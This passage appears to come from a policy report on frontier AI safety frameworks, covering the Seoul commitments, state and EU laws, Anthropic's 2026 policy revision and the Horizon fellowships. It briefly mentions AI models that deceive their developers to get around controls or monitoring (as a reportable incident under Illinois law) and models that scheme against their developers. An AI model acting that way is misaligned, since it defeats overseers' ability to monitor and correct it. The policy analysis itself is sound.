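Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. It listed dangerous capability levels and safeguards but did not match them, so the company would choose safeguards case by case. If the safeguards were not ready, Google could put the model on hold or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Karnofsky treats all three frameworks as closely resembling his example, but Google's first version fits less well because it set out the conditions for action without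 settling what the action would be.

### What the sixteen companies signed

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

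The text has eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Compared with Karnofsky's example, they leave most of the content to the companies.

| Part of the commitment | Karnofsky's example | The Seoul text |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Expert-level help that gives a novice a real chance of making a weapon | Each company sets its own, at the point where it would deem a severe risk "intolerable" (II) |
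| Test | Trials and questions about the skills the weapon requires | Companies assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I) |
| Safeguard | Users can't extract the advice and terrorists can't steal the weights | Each company explains how it will choose and apply safeguards (III) |
| Safeguard not ready | No release, and if necessary no further training | "In the extreme", no development or release (IV) |
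| Outside checks | Auditors and eventually regulators | Each company explains how outsiders are involved, "if at all" (VIII) |

Paragraph IV is the most demanding. Companies agreed to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds, and not to develop or deploy it at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below them. The White House pledges included no comparable promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are good enough, so it could keep the promise by choosing a threshold that no model would ever reach.

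Paragraph II limited this a little. Companies had to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risks. A note said it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Paragraph VII required companies to report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They could change their approach later if they explained why.

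*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the commitments for not mentioning models that scheme against their developers or the dangers of companies using powerful models internally. ARC Evals' proposal had covered internal use of a model able to help with weapons, so the Seoul commitments left out part of the original idea.

Governments committed to even less. In the Seoul Declaration, which Japan's foreign ministry published, they only "note" the companies' commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that ministers also agreed to work on risk thresholds themselves.

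### Who wrote the text

There is no public record of who drafted or negotiated the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The official page, UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), says only that leading organisations agreed to them. Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representatives, had led the talks with companies and other governments before the Bletchley summit, according to UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* credits the British and Korean organisers with securing a separate agreement between safety institutes at Seoul.

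Either British officials or somebody working from their October 2023 paper probably wrote the first draft of the Seoul commitments. The two documents define frontier AI in almost the same words and follow the same sequence, from thresholds to safeguards to the risk that remains and a possible halt. A second list in the Seoul text, which includes red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content, closely follows the White House pledges.

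The companies must have had some influence, since nobody could make them sign. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "if at all" look negotiated, though officials may have included them from the start to avoid a negotiation.

### Who kept the promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had their frameworks well before the deadline of 10 February 2025, and several other companies published theirs in the last few days before it. By March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Ten came from the original sixteen companies, and the other two came from Magic and Nvidia.

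METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows what the rest did. When METR compiled it, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that monitors technology companies, was stricter. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had published documents. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-minus.

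Most of the companies that complied were at the frontier. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, published a framework, compared with four of the ten other signatories. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found the same split in the earlier pledges, with the six members each scoring at least 66 per cent and the other ten averaging about 41 per cent. The forum's published advice on writing frameworks may have helped, but its members are also large companies with staff to spare for the work. For reducing catastrophic risk, a missing framework at IBM matters much less than one at OpenAI would.

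The frameworks scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compared all twelve with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The reviewers, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, accept that a new field will look bad beside industries with decades of practice. More damagingly, they found that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Under the Seoul text, outsiders should have been able to check whether companies had kept their commitments.

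The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had since published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### The objections

People worried about AI risk disagreed about RSPs from the start. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, a short explainer, summarises critics' complaints that the policies only promised future action, reduced the pressure for regulation, and shifted the burden of proof from the people building powerful models to the people worried about them.

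The complaint about the burden of proof is the hardest to answer. Under an RSP, a developer may continue until a test shows danger, whereas many critics wanted it to stop until it could show safety. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that RSPs were "pauses done right". ARC Evals argued that RSPs could appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Those who expect danger soon will expect the policy to stop development soon, while those who think the danger is remote will expect it to require little more than testing. This works only if the tests are accurate, as ARC Evals said. Anyone who doubts them has good reason to prefer a pause, and ARC Evals admitted that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that caught the danger without constant false alarms.

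The complaint that these commitments were promissory notes looked fair in 2023, when Anthropic had not yet defined the level above the one it was preparing for and said it would do so before it trained models that dangerous. Karnofsky answers that the commitments are experiments, and that companies will learn which thresholds and safeguards work only by trying to apply them. But the freedom to experiment also lets a company weaken a promise that has become inconvenient. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, including a major rewrite in February 2026.

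Nobody could enforce the promises, and some developers had been slow to keep an earlier one. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a *Politico* report that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access by late April 2024. When the magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

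That reply is roughly what critics had feared when they called RSPs a substitute for regulation. After readers complained, ARC Evals had edited its proposal in October 2023 to say that voluntary commitments would not be sufficient and that it did not intend them to replace regulation, "now or in the future". Karnofsky likewise expected companies to test the idea first, followed by standards and audits, and then regulation in perhaps two years. Some governments have since written safety frameworks into law, so the voluntary stage did not block regulation everywhere. The British government had already opposed early regulation in its March 2023 white paper, six months before anyone published an RSP, so RSPs are probably not the reason Britain has no bill.

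### Why it took only eight months

The Seoul announcement of 21 May 2024 came almost eight months after ARC Evals' post of 26 September 2023. Because the promise is voluntary, Anthropic's own announcement also counts as an adoption, and it came a week before ARC Evals, which invented the idea, had published it.

Companies adopted the idea quickly in large part because ARC Evals designed RSPs as something they could do by themselves, without a vote in any legislature. Some of the companies' staff had also discussed the idea while it was still being developed. Karnofsky writes that he spent this period mostly in private discussions, including encouraging companies to adopt such commitments, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. Researchers without such connections are unlikely to get an idea adopted as quickly.

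The summits created deadlines, and ministers in London and Seoul needed something to announce. By May 2024, three of the most important signatories had already written the kind of document the Seoul commitments called for. Signing required little of the other thirteen. They had almost nine months to publish and could set their own thresholds, and few people thought existing models were near any reasonable threshold.

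Some companies changed their practices. Anthropic said its security and testing teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for level 3. In May 2025 it switched on the level 3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. At a company like Cohere, which scored 8 per cent, there is much less evidence that the promise changed anything except the website.

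Green-Lowe could reasonably say that Karnofsky's private encouragement was advocacy, and that it worked because he and ARC Evals were talking to companies that already wanted to be persuaded. But they had something specific to advocate, which the safety movement had lacked in Congress that spring. Without their work, Seoul would probably still have produced a set of company promises, since the White House had shown how to get one, but it would more likely have been another list of good practices, with no thresholds and no promise to stop. Other industries have long used risk thresholds, so a large developer might have borrowed the idea within a year or two. Their work therefore probably led the few companies that took the commitment seriously to start preparing about a year earlier.

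## Safety frameworks in law, and Anthropic's 2026 revision

The sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had no legal duty to write them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring frameworks. The requirement already applies in the EU and California, and will take effect in New York in 2027 and Illinois in 2028. None of these laws specifies a capability at which every developer must stop. In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to publish a framework, gave up its general promise to stop.

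### What the laws require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but states these duties in very general terms. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in the details. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI review, Williams and Freund treat the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the concrete form of those duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that sign and follow the Code have a recognised way to show they comply with the Act, while others have to persuade the Commission by other means.

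A signatory writes a safety framework, gives it to the EU's AI Office and reports on each covered model before release. It also decides in advance which levels of risk it would accept, and may continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Of the four, this comes closest to the promise to halt in the Seoul commitments. As in those commitments, the company chooses the criteria, which is a weakness, but a regulator now sees the company's reasoning and can fine it.

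Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Before the bill passed, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the summaries on internal use confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

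The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although it did not tie this ban to any specific capability. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as now sharing one template, with much the same definitions and structure.

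Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework requirement and the annual audits both begin in January 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

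Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is a little generous in describing this as a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. The auditor checks whether the company wrote the required framework and followed it, so a company with very weak thresholds could pass. But an outsider will at least read the unredacted framework, which no American law required before.

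Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three states' deadlines for reporting incidents. The table lists these deadlines with the other main duties.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
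| Framework | Goes to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
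| Duty to stop | If the company judges the risk unacceptable by its own criteria | None | None | None based on risk |

The American fines are small. For a company at the $500 million revenue cut-off, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers details such as names, addresses and owners. A company that fails to file it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

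On catastrophic risk, the Illinois law leaves the important choices to the developer. The company defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, describes its safeguards, and explains how it reviews them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the company commits in its framework to stop at a certain threshold and then continues, the state can fine it, but the law doesn't require it to make that commitment. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

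This makes a strict promise legally riskier for a company than a vague one. Legislators could have avoided the problem by writing a minimum standard into the law, but then they would have had to decide what it should be, which the companies and METR had found very difficult.

The reporting duties are more specific. Under the Illinois law, critical safety incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Few people outside AI safety research worried about such deception before 2023. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company takes on some legal risk if it chooses to publish a reassuring report that is untrue.

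### How the framework got into law

These laws closely resemble the frameworks companies were already writing. The ten topics that an Illinois framework must cover include thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal use. METR's 2023 proposal covered most of them.

The findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025) give greater transparency as an aim and cite the report of the governor's expert group on frontier AI. The legislature also found that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. These findings are unusually good evidence of where the law came from, because legislators recorded that they were making an existing company practice compulsory.

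For Europe, the best evidence is that the independent experts who led work on the Code included Yoshua Bengio, who had written about if-then commitments in *Science*, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform the rules in California, New York and Europe, and Williams and Freund call the frameworks a foundation for those rules. All of them have some interest in believing this, but the California findings support them.

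SB 53 became law two years and three days after METR published its proposal, and took effect three months later. Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that regulation might follow in perhaps two years. The legal duty to have a framework came, if anything, a little sooner than that.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53. Green-Lowe could fairly cite the bill as a case in which advocates turned a researcher's idea into law. The companies' own practice probably helped the advocates a great deal, since a developer that has already published a safety framework can't easily argue that writing one is impossible.

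The laws changed less than they might appear to, because twelve companies already had frameworks by March 2025, before any of these duties applied. The laws make it harder for those companies to stop publishing them, and they add incident reports, fines and, in Illinois, audits. Most of the new conduct will come from those additions.

### What Anthropic changed

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. By then the company had loosened the details several times.

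In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed some of its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin required by its original policy, and the new version dropped that requirement. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records that in March 2025 the company also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it switched on its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, some of them convincing, but every change made the policy easier to meet.

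Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for a model that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic set the threshold at the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not cause a catastrophe by misusing the model or stealing its weights. Its own, more modest plan is to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of its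 critical development work, use AI to search them for problems, and report what it finds.

Two kinds of document replaced much of the old system. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

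Anthropic has to show a report to outside reviewers only if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. By April, Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals. One was to start its ambitious security projects, which is much easier than finishing them.

Anthropic kept its level 3 protections, which were already working. It also kept a promise to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Either situation would be very hard to establish, because Anthropic would need reliable information about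 what its competitors are building or how safe it is.

Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards but let the company relax them if competitors were careless. Anthropic broadened this exception in 2024 to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund explain that the 2026 revision reversed this approach, so Anthropic now begins with less demanding safeguards and adds to them if competitors are careful or far behind.

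Four smaller revisions followed by July. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic could still choose to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose when it redacts something from a Risk Report. It also let Anthropic limit access to the unredacted version to as few as 200 employees, where previously all regular staff could see it.

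Version 3.4 also changed the AI research threshold. Anthropic now doesn't count the threshold as crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if it estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady trend may continue without accelerating. This is reasonable, but it lets AI take over a very large share of the research without crossing the threshold, provided other sources of progress slow down at the same time.

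### Why Anthropic said it changed

Anthropic's main reason for the revision is a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while the others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

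This argument holds only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its competing there increases it. That may be true, but nobody has measured either effect, and the company has a financial reason to believe it. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but say Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation than it does.

The tests also gave no clear answer for a long period, and an if-then commitment works best when there is one. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Even a large laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

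Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the original idea and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, led the rewrite. He argued that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to either meet security standards he thought impossible in the time available or stop. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed those thresholds, though he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable decision. His admission deserves some weight because it reflects badly on his employer.

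The new policy removes most of this pressure by making the consequences of a bad finding much milder for Anthropic. This should make the company more candid, but it also means that a bad finding changes little. The policy hasn't removed the ambiguity, since METR still found it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

Karnofsky also believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with biological weapons without the old policy, because the work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. He is unsure whether this was worth all the effort. He worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from duller security improvements that would have protected the company more generally.

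### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects much of the reaction. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had broken important promises but was right to admit this before it had to act against them. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts much of the field's online discussion, called the old policy "obviously unworkable". He said Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it, but should still be held to account for breaking its promises.

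Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always allowed revisions and had an exception in case competitors were careless. Karnofsky says he was trying to prepare the way for regulation, and that a voluntary pause by one company was never his main aim. His earlier writing is mostly consistent with this, since it discussed escape clauses and described company commitments as a step towards law.

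But Anthropic encouraged a stronger reading. In 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Habryka says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained, also in 2023, that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were very clear. Hubinger has since said he was describing where the lines were and did not mean that they could never move. This is a fair account of his words, although few readers at the time would have drawn the distinction.

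Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more. He thinks the new policy is better, but he also thinks the company's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far firmer than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also said that discussion of something like version 3 had been widely accessible to staff since January 2025. So for about a year, outsiders relied on a policy that Anthropic was already thinking of replacing.

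The criticism that matters most for policy came from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who said Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas replied that the intention had instead been to make such commitments easier to put into law by showing that they worked. Both may be right about different people. No official has said publicly that Anthropic's policy persuaded them to hold back on regulation.

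Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports. He took the change as evidence that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a clear threshold, danger could increase gradually without ever causing alarm. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive, particularly because they thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports would make the company more transparent. They also thought an honest policy was better than one the company would not follow. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

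### Did if-then commitments fail?

In a public exchange with Karnofsky after the revision, Habryka drew the much broader conclusion that if-then commitments were dead. By his account, the field had a choice in 2023 between telling policymakers that AI was already moving too fast and asking them to agree to act later if tests showed danger. The field put most of its resources into the second plan, including the organisations that built the tests. He argued that the plan ended with no clear tests and nobody bound to act on them.

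Karnofsky agreed that some of the founding hopes now looked untenable, but blamed a lack of political will to slow AI down by any method. He thought this was an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate pause, which had made no progress. He said testing models and matching safeguards to the results had changed how companies behaved, and that parts of SB 53 and the EU Code looked much like the policies he had promoted.

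The laws partly support both Karnofsky and Habryka. Karnofsky is right that the framework survived. All four sets of rules require developers to set thresholds, assess their models against them and explain their safeguards, which is recognisably METR's idea from 2023. Habryka was wrong to say that no company had signed an if-then commitment, since sixteen signed weak ones at Seoul.

But Habryka is right about his main concern. Under the three American laws, a bad test result has no automatic legal consequence beyond what the company has written into its own framework. Thresholds for training compute and revenue determine which companies face the heaviest duties, and officials can apply them without testing a model. Only the EU Code connects a company's risk assessment to its decision whether to proceed, and it lets the company set the criteria. Karnofsky himself accepts that regulation has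 not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

Habryka also claimed that there had been more appetite for direct restrictions, such as legal liability for harm or moratoriums on data centres. The laws that passed show little sign of this. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have made developers more directly liable, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases before the ban took effect. Governors were willing to sign disclosure laws but not laws that could keep a model off the market, whether or not those laws involved a test.

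The argument about resources is harder to settle. Habryka estimated that plans of this kind had taken about 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding. Karnofsky replied that interest in testing came before if-then commitments and always attracted more resources, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the effect inside Anthropic, and estimated that the policy was responsible for perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the company's safety work.

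Beth Barnes, METR's founder, denied that her organisation had taken many people from other safety work, saying that only two or three of its current staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another participant named more than a dozen METR employees who had been around the field for years and would probably have found other useful work in it. Barnes answered that most of them had never held a full-time technical post. The other participant's broader count is better for judging what the field gave up, because advocacy doesn't require a technical background.

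Habryka's 60 per cent is only an impression, because nobody has sorted these organisations' staff by the kind of work they did, as Green-Lowe did for researchers and advocates. Even an accurate figure would not show that the effort was wasted, since tests are useful to governments and the public even when companies have not promised to act on the results, and METR still runs them. Only the time people spent on the promises themselves, drafting company policies and persuading companies to adopt them, should count against if-then commitments, and that was probably a small part of the total.

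Habryka would have preferred many of these people to make the case for existential risk directly to policymakers, which is close to what Green-Lowe wants. The state bills offer some support for this approach. The legislatures of California and New York both passed bills that could have stopped a model's release, and in each state the governor was the obstacle. Another paper on thresholds would probably not have changed either governor's mind. More advocates might have, although the companies would also have sent more lobbyists.

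## Policy fellowships as a route into government

A policy fellowship places a specialist temporarily in a government office or think tank, and an outside organisation usually pays the salary. The former CSET staff who shaped the chip controls were officials with the president's backing. Fellowships offer a more junior way into government, including for people who have never worked in policy. A fellow in a senator's office is hard to classify in Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates, because the fellow works for the senator.

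### How the Horizon Fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the best-known of these programmes for AI. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot got the idea while recruiting for CSET in 2019. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, he recalls applicants who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and he knew of very few programmes that could prepare them.

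Open Philanthropy agreed to a trial, and lists a January 2022 grant of $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows. That is about $191,000 each, including the cost of running the programme and paying some of the hosts. Only five of the 15 went into government, joining Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Pentagon, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks and similar organisations, including CSET. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit.

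Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for applications for its 2027 group. Applicants answer written questions, give references, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. They need to know a lot about AI, biotechnology or another new technology, but they can be self-taught. They apply to work in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, can work only at think tanks.

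Successful applicants train online and part-time from January to March while keeping their existing jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting specialists. In April and May they approach the offices they would like to join. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but the offices decide who gets an offer. Most fellows choose from several offers.

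Horizon pays the fellow, and the host directs and supervises all the work. The base salary for 2027 is $78,000 for a junior fellow, $130,000 for a fellow and at least $190,000 at the newly added senior fellow level. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said at the time that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, according to its job advertisement from early 2026, with another 35 joining that year, the largest group so far. People who applied by the August 2026 deadline will probably not start work until the following summer, so in July 2026 Horizon also advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship. According to Opportunity Desk, the fellowship sends experienced people to executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security.

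### Similar programmes

TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Sixteen fellows began one-year terms in January 2026 (TechCongress, 2026). They were its sixteenth group, so the practice of placing technologists in Congress is older than Horizon. TechCongress fellows also work on a broader range of subjects than Horizon's fellows, including data privacy and energy as well as AI and export controls (TechCongress, *Where They're Serving*, 2026). One engineer in the January 2026 group joined the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees chip exports (TechCongress, *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*).

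GovAI mostly trains people to do research. Its fellowships had 74 full-time participants in 2025, about twice as many as Horizon's largest group. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* describes a three-month programme in which participants choose a project, work on it under an expert's guidance and meet people who work on AI policy. Participants who stay in research add to the imbalance that Green-Lowe complains about. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out plans for a larger presence in Washington and more help for people who want careers outside research and policy.

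In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology takes doctoral students for about three months, often with money from a public research council. They write briefings for members of both Houses, so they don't work for any one politician. This removes much of the worry about donors gaining influence over a particular office, but gives the students little chance to help write a bill. The British AI taskforce avoided the problem of donor influence by hiring researchers as government staff.

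### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Horizon and Open Philanthropy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Other current or former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and three federal departments.

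Paying fellows in this way is legal. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside organisations lend staff to federal agencies, and Politico describes it as covering Congress as well. Congress also has ethics rules for people who work there while being paid by someone else. The dispute was about what fellows should work on. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, said they should not handle subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would draft legislation and educate members of Congress.

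Critics also thought Open Philanthropy had a financial interest. It had given a grant to OpenAI, one of its programme officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing regime would protect the largest companies from competitors, because only a few companies could cope with it. She also thought that a focus on human extinction would lead Congress to neglect the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI was already causing.

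Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that it had received no shares for its grant to OpenAI and that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies most. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not select people for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct them to particular offices. Heinrich's office said the senator decided policy and senior staff always supervised the fellow.

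The financial charge is fairly weak. The two companies disagreed about licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to introduce and Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed that June because it looked like "picking winners". But a funder can have a strong interest in a policy without profiting from it. Open Philanthropy wanted Washington to take catastrophic risks more seriously, and Politico found a programme document from August 2022 that invited candidates who shared this concern. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Horizon had since dropped the invitation from its website, so Zwetsloot's denial may have been accurate in 2023, but it is less convincing for the programme's first year.

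David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. Neither organisation provided it. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's budget it still provided.

Tax filings now partly show who funds Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants worth about $30.1 million from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another 59 per cent came through charities that manage donor-advised funds, which let people give without being named in the filings. Horizon takes no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs, and Zwetsloot says it refuses donors who want to influence specific policies.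 Outsiders can't check how well that works without knowing who most of the donors are.

Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other organisations pay for fellows in Congress, naming TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This is good evidence that the arrangement is not unusual. However, Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $240,000 and $150,000 from Horizon to these two organisations, so the programmes are not entirely separate.

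### Attacks from the right, and doubts among allies

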